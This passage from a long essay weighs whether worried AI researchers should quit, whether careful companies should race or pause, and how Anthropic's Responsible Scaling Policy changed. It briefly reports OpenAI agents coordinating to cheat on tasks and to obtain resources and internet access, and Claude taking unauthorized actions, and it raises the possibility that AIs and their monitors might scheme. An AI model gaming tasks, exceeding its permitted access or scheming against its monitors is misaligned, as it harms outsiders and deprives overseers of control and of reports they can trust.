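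Even so, a month could still be useful if AI systems do the research. Ten thousand copies of a model, each working at the speed of a person, would do about 830 years of work in that time. This probably exaggerates what they could achieve, since some experiments require long training runs that extra workers can't shorten. People would also have to check the results, and they would be relying on AI systems whose own alignment was in doubt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts great weight on automated alignment research because human researchers are too few and too slow, but it still concludes that it matters how much time the AIs have.

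Plan C also rests on an older argument, that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument against a pause in AI development in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models. She argued that alignment researchers have to try a method on a real system, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She added that before GPT-3 was released in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and she thought their theoretical work from those years had achieved very little and might even have done harm.

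Belrose also thought that any realistic pause would leave out some countries and computer hardware. Chips would keep improving, so when the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much more powerful models. Researchers would then face a large jump in capability instead of a series of small ones they could learn from.

Her argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei also thinks a slowdown made little sense then. But a company that stopped training in December 2026 would still have models far more capable than GPT-4, which would give researchers enough to study for some time. Alexander wants to stop as late as possible because researchers would miss whatever they could learn only from a still stronger model.

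She was also too optimistic about alignment. She wrote that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, training would detect this and almost surely make it less likely to do so. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated in the 2026 incidents to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. These were not secret murder plots, so they don't directly refute her claim about training, but they are hard to reconcile with her claim that alignment was keeping up. The same incidents support her view that people learn things from real systems that they don't learn from theory. Companies learned how large groups of agents behave by running them, and some of the resulting harm fell on outsiders.

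Developers can also study new systems and go slowly at the same time. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one. He thinks this would help people improve alignment step by step, as Belrose wanted, and it would do so by slowing the companies down. This requirement would not suit Plan C well in its pure form, though, because the careful companies would have to show their best models to the rivals they were trying to stay ahead of.

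### What the people who stay can do

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an earlier post against individual withdrawal, describes the ideal that some critics were working towards as a field in which nobody cares about the risk, because everyone who worried about AI has left the companies that build it. Its author considers nearly all such withdrawals highly counterproductive.

Alexander says that AI companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings to decide those teams' budgets. He imagines worried people inside the company as one more influence on those decisions. This is more believable than a lone employee halting a training run, but it would also achieve less.

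The calculation about resignations weakens the case for staying in capabilities work. If losing one ordinary researcher delays a project by nine hours, keeping her adds about nine hours to its lead, and most of the lead would exist without her. The case for staying is better for an alignment researcher, who may belong to a small team and be hard to replace, and better still for a manager who can decide whether the company uses up its lead. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, all of them should quit. His argument against it is far more convincing for alignment staff than for the much larger number of people who make the models more capable.

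There are options besides quitting and racing. Irving points out that a company could stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. It would still lose ground to its rivals, but it would keep its careful people.

### Staying careful, and knowing when to stop

Plan C works only if careful companies stay careful as the pressure grows, and the record so far is discouraging. The pseudonymous critic rahulxyz (2026) recalls in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and says that they have since done roughly nothing to slow down. Amodei once said on a podcast that Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than other companies. Anthropic then released Claude 3 in 2024 and claimed that it was better than GPT-4. Within weeks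 of the calls for a slower pace in September 2026, the companies had released more models that seemed to beat the previous best.

rahulxyz concludes that people should ignore whatever the companies say about risk. That goes too far, since Amodei asked for common limits and didn't promise to slow down alone. The trouble is that the record can't settle the matter. A company that sincerely intends to burn its lead will race until the last moment, and so will one that has no such intention. Anthropic has also changed the safety policy that set out when it would hold back, so the written commitments are not a fixed guide either.

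The pressure to keep going will probably be greatest just when the company is supposed to stop. A model close to superintelligence would be worth more than anything the company had ever sold, and its investors, and perhaps its government, would want it to continue. If two companies had agreed to pause together, each would also have to trust the other not to carry on in secret. People who stay to influence this decision are betting that they will still have a say in it.

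The company must also judge when to stop, which means estimating how close its own models are to being dangerous and how far behind its rivals are. If it stops too early, it will use up its lead studying models too weak for it to learn what it needs to know, and if it stops too late, it may already have built something it can't control. Rivals keep their best models secret, so the company may have much less time than it believes.

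People who agree on waiting to pause can disagree widely about how long to wait. Decker says there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a model that looks harmless in hindsight. Yet many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already consider the unreleased models Mills described too unsafe to release. Decker and these employees could both be right, since a model can be unfit for release without being able to kill everyone. But a company that waited for its staff to agree on when to pause might never do so.

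Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, because an AI might be scheming, and so might the AIs that monitor it. He concludes that a pause until alignment is solved would never end. The same uncertainty is a problem for Plan C, in which the pause ends when rivals catch up. The careful company must then release its superintelligence or let a rival go first, whether or not its researchers have finished.

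## The view that those who object should stop and speak out

Some critics think nobody should work towards the last-minute choice that Plan C could lead to. In their view, people who believe a technology could kill everyone should stop building it and say why, whatever their rivals do.

The usual statement of this view comes from an opponent. Mowshowitz quotes the three planks by which Alexander defined SURA:

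- Employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on safety, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Companies that take it seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue.

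Alexander adds that SURA comes with no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. Irving calls this a strawman and says Alexander admits as much deep in his essay.

Mowshowitz, who defends this view, says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that" and ideally tell others to stop too. He treats this as the obvious first answer and thinks someone would need a very good reason to reject it.

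Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, says that every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, although ideally everyone would pause and then agree on safe standards. She also expects a pause by one country to help, because if the United States stopped, its competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would need longer to reach the same insights. The strength of this spillover argument depends on how much of the competitors' progress comes from copying.

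In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace guessed that some efforts to slow AI were worthwhile, but her main complaint was that people dismissed the idea without thinking about it. Grace (2026) is more emphatic. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Some people fear that AI development, once stopped, would not restart for a very long time. She compares them to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

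### What a departure could change

When someone resigns, the project loses their skill. For an ordinary researcher, that loss delays the project by about nine hours. People who recommend resigning are mostly counting on other effects.

Leaving can weaken a company's legitimacy. A company that employs people known for worrying about its technology looks safer to outsiders than it would without them, and those who leave withdraw that endorsement. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists among the objections to his own decision to join Anthropic in November 2025 that his presence could lead people to trust the company's commitment to safety more than they should.

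A resignation is also a *costly signal*, an act that requires such a large sacrifice that sincere people are much more likely to perform it than insincere ones. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a particular researcher is really afraid. If frightened researchers give worried interviews 60% of the time and others 30% of the time, an interview raises the estimate to 33%. If frightened researchers resign in protest 10% of the time and others 1% of the time, a resignation raises it to 71%. In this invented example, a resignation is more persuasive than an interview even though it is rarer.

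Coxon's resignation shows that speaking out can fail to convince people. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Some people still suspected a publicity stunt, which Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, attributes to a deep distrust of everyone in the industry. Even people who believe that the person who resigned is afraid still have to decide whether the fear is justified.

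Critics who stay at a company may also gain credibility by doing so. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that a warning might be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, as it would for an employee with shares in the company. The commenter doubted that this would work on the general public, and thought that people who speak to outsiders should be as visibly free of conflicts of interest as possible.

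The largest effect defenders hope for is that departures will make stopping thinkable. Grace points out in an essay for AI Impacts that people coordinate on a huge scale without any treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, though they are arguably more attractive than modern ones, because it is not done. If enough respected researchers refused to do some kind of AI work, it might become "not done" even among people who never accepted the arguments about extinction.

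Grace also guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown. That guess now looks wrong, since the leaders' own public warnings have not stopped their companies from releasing stronger models. Believing that AI is dangerous has not made building it unattractive, at least to them. A social norm that makes the work embarrassing seems more promising. A resignation could contribute to such a norm, though whether any has done so is an empirical question.

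### When it makes sense to race

People who say that the careful side has to race usually have an arms race in mind. Grace argues that this may be the wrong model. In her version of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds while the other doesn't takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

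She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, so that both players lose 10 units whoever built. If *p* is the chance of disaster, one player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| **Pass** | 0 | −10 |

Grace works through the case where *p* is 50%. If the rival passes, building gives −1 and passing gives 0. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and passing gives −10. So each player does best by doing what the other does, and two players who trust each other can both pass, since neither would gain by building.

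According to the table, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the risk is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Between those levels, the player should do what the rival does.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and her choice to make extinction no worse than losing to a rival matters a great deal. If extinction has a payoff of -100 and losing stays at -10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, so a player who expects the rival to pass should also pass at quite modest levels of risk. The upper threshold stays at 90% because, in this game, a second builder adds nothing to the danger a rival creates by building alone.

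The case for building assumes that someone else would do it anyway, and without that assumption, the decision can change quickly. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and a rival building alone creates a 20% risk of it. If a worried company also builds, making both sides hurry and pushing the risk above 27%, it would have done better not to build. So the company can't justify racing just by showing that its rivals won't stop. It also has to consider how much danger its own participation adds.

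A second model in Grace's essay gives each player a budget to divide between safety and capabilities. In one of her examples, a player whose rival spends everything on capabilities does best by spending everything on safety, even though this leaves no chance of finishing first, compared with 50% for spending nothing on safety. Half of the safety work also protects the rival's system. An unaligned system in this example has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.

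This result depends on the rival using the work, and Grace calls the models flawed in many ways. She claims only that it is far from obvious whether one should go faster or slower. Still, the example is awkward for both sides of the SURA dispute. It supports a company giving up capabilities research while its rival races, which Alexander opposes. But the company does as much safety work as it can instead, so the example gives safety researchers no reason to quit.

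### Whether it is wrong to take part

Some critics would refuse to take part even if refusing had no good effects. They think it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone, whatever other people do. This is a *deontological* argument, meaning it treats some acts as wrong even when they would lead to the best available result. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but he agrees that racing to build such a thing looks rather evil by deontological standards.

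Philosophers have discussed a similar case since 1973, when Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

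A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job because the weapons would arrive more slowly and his family would have an income. Williams rejected this reasoning because he thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others will do if they refuse. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments he has organised his life around. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer express his own convictions. Williams described this as an attack on George's integrity.

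Alexander's advice to worried researchers is close to the advice of George's colleague, but integrity is a weak reason for rejecting it. An appeal to integrity protects any deep commitment, including an engineer's lifelong commitment to automating the economy. It also focuses on George, when the weapons threaten other people.

A better version of the argument is that everyone alive would bear the risk of a deadly AI, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. Grace writes that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world. Carlsmith thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, although he went to work for one that he believes is doing so. If people have a right not to bear this risk, they don't lose it because somebody else was about to violate it, just as a thief has to return a stolen wallet even if another thief was about to take it.

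This argument needs some threshold of risk, because almost any research could contribute remotely to a disaster. The risk from AI is well above any threshold most people would accept, if the builders' own estimates are right. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. The median machine learning researcher in the surveys Grace cited in 2022 put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. But someone who sincerely believes the risk is one in a billion could accept the moral principle and keep working.

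### When "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* distinguishes the excuse that my contribution is too small to matter from the excuse that someone else would make it if I didn't.

Glover answered the first by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Instead of stealing one villager's bowl of 100 beans, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's meal, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concluded that if it takes 100 such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person who performs one has caused a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, the researchers at a large project can't all dismiss nine hours as insignificant.

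This argument doesn't answer the second excuse, that someone else will do it if you don't. If a spare bandit is waiting to take your place, the villagers go hungry whether or not you join the raid. Glover's reply was to look harder at the side effects, such as how a refusal influences other people. He was suspicious of anyone whose only reason for refusing was to keep their own hands clean.

Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit thought it was a mistake to conclude that neither has harmed him. If three companies are each about to build a deadly system,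 none can escape blame by pointing at the other two.

Parfit also defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. In a further case, X poisons a man, who will soon die in pain. Y then saves someone else's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly, and does it only because the man is already dying. X alone has harmed him, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him.

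This could excuse a company that races only because others do and would stop if they stopped, provided that its taking part protects people. But a company that wants this excuse should say publicly on what terms it would stop.

William MacAskill took a more permissive view in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), arguing that people can often do more good in a lucrative career, even a morally controversial one, than at a charity. If they turn down a job at a bank, he reasoned, another banker will do any harm the job involves and probably won't give away much of the salary. But he and Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later advised against almost any job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem greater.

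MacAskill's original argument relied on the donations as well as on replaceability, and a worried engineer likewise needs more than replaceability to justify taking the job. If she is perfectly replaceable, the world loses nothing when she refuses, so even a weak moral reason against taking part is enough for her to refuse. Replaceability may reduce her share of the blame, but it gives her no reason to accept. George's colleague seems to have understood this, since he also mentioned the zealous rival.

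A worker who leaves is also rarely replaced perfectly. The person who fills the vacancy usually leaves another job, and somewhere along the chain a post stays empty or goes to someone less able. A refusal therefore removes some labour from a field, though usually less than one worker's worth. Even a tiny effect could matter when everyone's life is at stake. If a resignation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But a safety researcher can make the same calculation in favour of staying, and neither the researcher nor the person who resigns can be sure that such a small effect will help rather than harm.

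The excuse also becomes circular when everybody uses it. Each leading AI company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, partly because the others use the same excuse. The test Vitalik Buterin applies to racing, which is rooted in the Golden Rule and Immanuel Kant's ethics, rules out such excuses.

When people ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, Carlsmith replies that some companies, and some that might join them, say things that suggest they would charge ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. A careful company's choice doesn't influence theirs, so it can't assume they will follow the rule it sets for itself. He is right that a rule that would be best if everyone followed it can be a bad guide when some people won't. But this doesn't justify racing, because a company with reckless rivals has other options. Carlsmith himself thinks a time may come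 when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or publicly available alignment research.

### Elections, armies and doomsday devices

Pace records an exchange in which Alexander and his critics also argue by analogy. Alexander supports the Democratic Party as the lesser of two evils, and compares SURA to telling good citizens to stop voting for it. He thinks countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter but stays on it because he thinks that if good people left, bad ones would dominate public debate.

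All four analogies keep the feature that matters most to Alexander, that the worse side gains if the better side withdraws. The election analogy leaves out the effect on timing. Americans vote on a fixed date however many people donate to the Democrats, whereas a company that joins the AI race may bring superintelligence closer. An election also has to produce a winner, but it is possible for nobody to build superintelligence for a long time.

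Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, whereas Anthropic chose to enter the race. A Ukrainian victory would remove the threat without endangering the whole world, but Anthropic's own product could be the disaster.

Nuclear disarmament is a closer comparison, because the weapons threaten everyone. But a country keeps its arsenal to deter enemies, and can do so without firing it. It isn't clear that one company's superintelligence would deter another company from building its own, and a misaligned system could kill people without anyone deciding to use it.

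Pace replaces these with cases in which the better side is doing the same dangerous thing. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a citizens' militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, one country is racing to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and a different country is racing to make the same threat first. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the first group should reward the second or act against it too.

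The answer is easy only because Pace has changed the situation. His government is strong enough to stop both groups and has already dealt with the worse one. Alexander's Plan C is for a world where nobody has managed to do that. The nuclear example also involves deliberate threats, while the main fear about AI companies is that they will lose control by accident.

Pace's third case fits Plan C better. In it, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build a competitor that is just as addictive and deadly. They plan to get all the users, then either make it safe or persuade everyone to give up social media. Like Plan C, this involves building the dangerous thing first and promising to fix it later. But the case leaves out the planned pause. Alexander wants careful companies to stop before their systems can kill everyone, while the second network is deadly the whole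 time it is growing.

His last example is an AI safety company that switches to building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. The example is useful because it presents the question as one an employee would face. But a doomsday device's only purpose is destruction, so the comparison would fail if a careful team could make superintelligence safe.

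The two men's examples assume different levels of danger. In Alexander's, people can live with a victory by the better side, while in Pace's it would be nearly as deadly as a victory by the worse one. Alexander's comparison with Twitter works quite well for a safety researcher, whose departure could leave less careful people in charge. Pace's second social network is probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to train a stronger model.

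### Safety work inside a racing company

Carlsmith is a difficult case for SURA because he accepts so much of it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly working on the risks of AI. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction, or of playing an important part in it, and that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He believes the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might. Yet he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document setting out how they should behave.

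Carlsmith admits that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. He thinks a particular job can be an exception, and gives the work of Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez on AI safety at Anthropic as examples. He also tends to think that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like and doesn't consider it decisive. He bases his view that such jobs are morally permissible largely on an intuition about people he knows. One reader objected that his post read like a full justification for turning the job down, and that it ignored the option of working against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty.

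In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues that if a worried person refuses an alignment job, someone equally skilled who doesn't care about extinction will take it, because plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. As in George's case, the benefit of taking the job has to come from the difference between the two candidates. The worried one might choose research that could still work on a superintelligence, while the other might only patch the faults of existing models.

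Halberstadt describes the opposing argument that companies can't release a model until they have aligned it well enough to use, so alignment research might speed them up even if its methods would fail on a superintelligence. The research could also prevent a small disaster that would have frightened people into a pause. The first worry is plausible, given the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are already holding back. The second is an uncomfortable reason to refuse safety work, because it depends on people getting hurt.

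Whether a safety researcher should quit therefore depends more on their work than on their job title. Safety methods that a company shares with everyone can protect people whoever wins the race, as in Grace's second model. Work that mainly helps the next product pass its safety tests is closer to capabilities research, and the case for quitting it is almost as strong as the case for quitting capabilities research itself.

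The duty to speak out is harder to reconcile with staying. If researchers can keep their jobs only by never saying publicly that the world should stop, their silence helps mislead people about the danger. Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for writing specifically about his work there, but can otherwise publish what he likes as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He recognises that social pressure could still restrain him, and says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

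Halberstadt recommends that people state their red lines publicly before they take such a job. Halberstadt also thinks that resigning later, especially in coordination with colleagues, would influence the employer and the public far more than never having applied. If that is right, the people best placed to speak out are those who took the job despite advice not to. But they have to be willing to resign after years in which their salary, shares and friendships have given them reasons to stay.

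## The view that projects should hold back on conditions

A company that fears its own technology can make its restraint depend on what its rivals do. It can promise to slow down if they do, and carry on until then. Or it can stop first for a limited time, and start again if no rival follows. Supporters of either approach think a company that keeps racing whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to stop, and one that stops for good loses its influence over how others build the technology.

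*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out an early scheme for developers to pause together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and alerts the others, who pause related work too. The developers study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. In one of the paper's four versions, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. A pause begins after a developer has found a danger, so nobody has to guess whether a rival is about to stop. But the developer that finds the danger has to admit it to competitors.

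### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic started with a promise that didn't depend on what rivals did. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to hold the model back. In 2024 it described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

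Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy's results in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*. The company thinks the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and it began using the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic takes some credit for these developments. The timing is consistent with that claim, but nobody knows what the other companies and the legislators would have done without Anthropic's example.

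Anthropic also kept changing the rules. In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between full assessments of a model, from three months to six. It also decided that a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help would trigger more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month in which the third level came into force, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that they hardly affected the risk. Anthropic gave technical reasons for the other changes too, and all of its reasons may be good, but it was rewriting promises meant to bind itself.

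The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up, in version 3.0, its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a *collective action problem*, in which nobody can get the result everyone wants by acting alone. Like Alexander, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

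Anthropic had other reasons as well:

- **Tests of dangerous capabilities were inconclusive.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt them to act, but they had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
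- **The higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

To its credit, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't promise to meet the higher levels alone, when it could have technically kept its promise by defining them so that they were easy to meet. But it withdrew the promise because it feared that a careful developer would pause while careless ones raced ahead, a situation that it writes "has not yet arisen".

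Changing a rule before an emergency has some merit. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped this one because it expected the sacrifice to become large. That affects how much weight its newer promises deserve.

Some critics never believed the old promise, arguing that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. Others say that voluntary risk reports will never stop a company from training stronger models. Defenders reply that a voluntary policy can be useful without being fully reliable, because legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do. Both sides could be right, since a policy that a company might not keep can still be a good model for a law.

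### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has an appendix on competitors. It contains three commitments, each with its own trigger.

| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
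| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

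Both promises to delay depend on the phrase "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and even faster progress seems likely to follow. Doubling is a demanding test because it means two years' growth in one. If better algorithms and more hardware normally multiply the effective computing power behind AI by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81.

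In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the speed test, even if progress would be far slower without AI. AI systems could therefore do much of the research without triggering either promise to delay. Anthropic is the one to judge whether the acceleration Amodei has described since the summer amounts to double the earlier speed.

One of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies when it is well ahead, and the other when all of its close rivals are careful. Neither applies if even one careless rival is close behind. People usually mean this case when they talk about a race, and it is probably the normal one, since the leading companies are perhaps a month apart. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up would also be hard to find, because every company keeps its best models secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is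 in and will have to use its best judgment.

Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead looks much like Alexander's plan to burn the lead. It would start earlier, when AI can take over AI research rather than on the brink of superintelligence. Both end when the lead is gone, even if the danger remains.

Outside these situations, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway, they need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must then also explain in its risk report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company can therefore still go ahead on the argument that someone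 else would, but it has to defend that argument in writing.

The appendix leaves Anthropic free to do more. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had paused some training by the start of September.

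### Stopping first and looking around

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, would reverse the order. A company that follows the appendix looks at its rivals and then decides whether to wait. In Irving's plan it stops, and looks at its rivals afterwards. The plan works like this:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research. It can halt only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments meant to make models more capable.
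2. It decides for itself what counts as pausing, in terms of its own teams and projects. This disrupts its other work less, and is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.
3. It offers to work with other companies and countries on a stronger definition, so that its pause gradually becomes compatible with theirs.
4. It moves its capabilities researchers to alignment and products and doesn't dismiss them.
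5. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

Irving thinks Alexander's conclusions fail against a plan like this, and a rough calculation shows why they might. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example in which stopping alone is a bad bet. A company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Suppose also that a pause has a 25% chance of persuading the others to join, and that AI has a 90% chance of going well if they do. Stopping for good then gives 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 60%, or 67.5%, well below the 80% from carrying on.

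If the company instead resumes when nobody joins, and the lost time has cut its own chance of success from 80% to 78%, the total is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 78%, or 81%, slightly better than carrying on. If the failed pause cuts the company's chance to 76%, the total falls to 79.5% and carrying on is better. An argument against stopping for good may therefore not apply to a two-month pause, though these invented numbers can't establish that a company should pause.

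Irving also disputes the argument that a conditional pause must be easier to get, since a company that would stop alone should be even happier to stop along with its rivals. A conditional promise requires managers to act on evidence about what their rivals are doing and how those rivals will respond. Irving points out that such evidence is ambiguous and that companies tend not to act on it.

A rival's silence can be ambiguous. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its main rival does, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival has secretly stopped training. The rival then releases nothing for three months. If such a silence is 95% likely when the rival has stopped and 50% likely when it hasn't, the chance that it has stopped rises to only 45%. Few boards would halt their most valuable project on those odds, and the rival's board may face the same uncertainty if the company has also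 been quiet.

Under Irving's plan, a company pauses first and needs evidence about its rivals only when deciding whether to resume. This postpones the problem of getting that evidence, but it also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. A company that can't tell what its rivals are doing stays paused until somebody makes the case for resuming, whereas under a conditional promise it would keep training.

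A fixed end date would make that decision simpler, but it would also let a rival know exactly how long it had to wait. A rival that wants a lasting mutual pause has a good reason to join before the date, because the chance will be gone afterwards, but one that wants to get ahead can stay out and use the time to advance.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a similar order for countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American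 lead over China is much shorter, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Countries have more time to pause first than companies do. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is still several times the gap between the leading American companies.

### Asking for the means to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development in case systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage the risks. The company also warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

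A month later, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies made a similar request in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They say industry and governments may need the option to gain time, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

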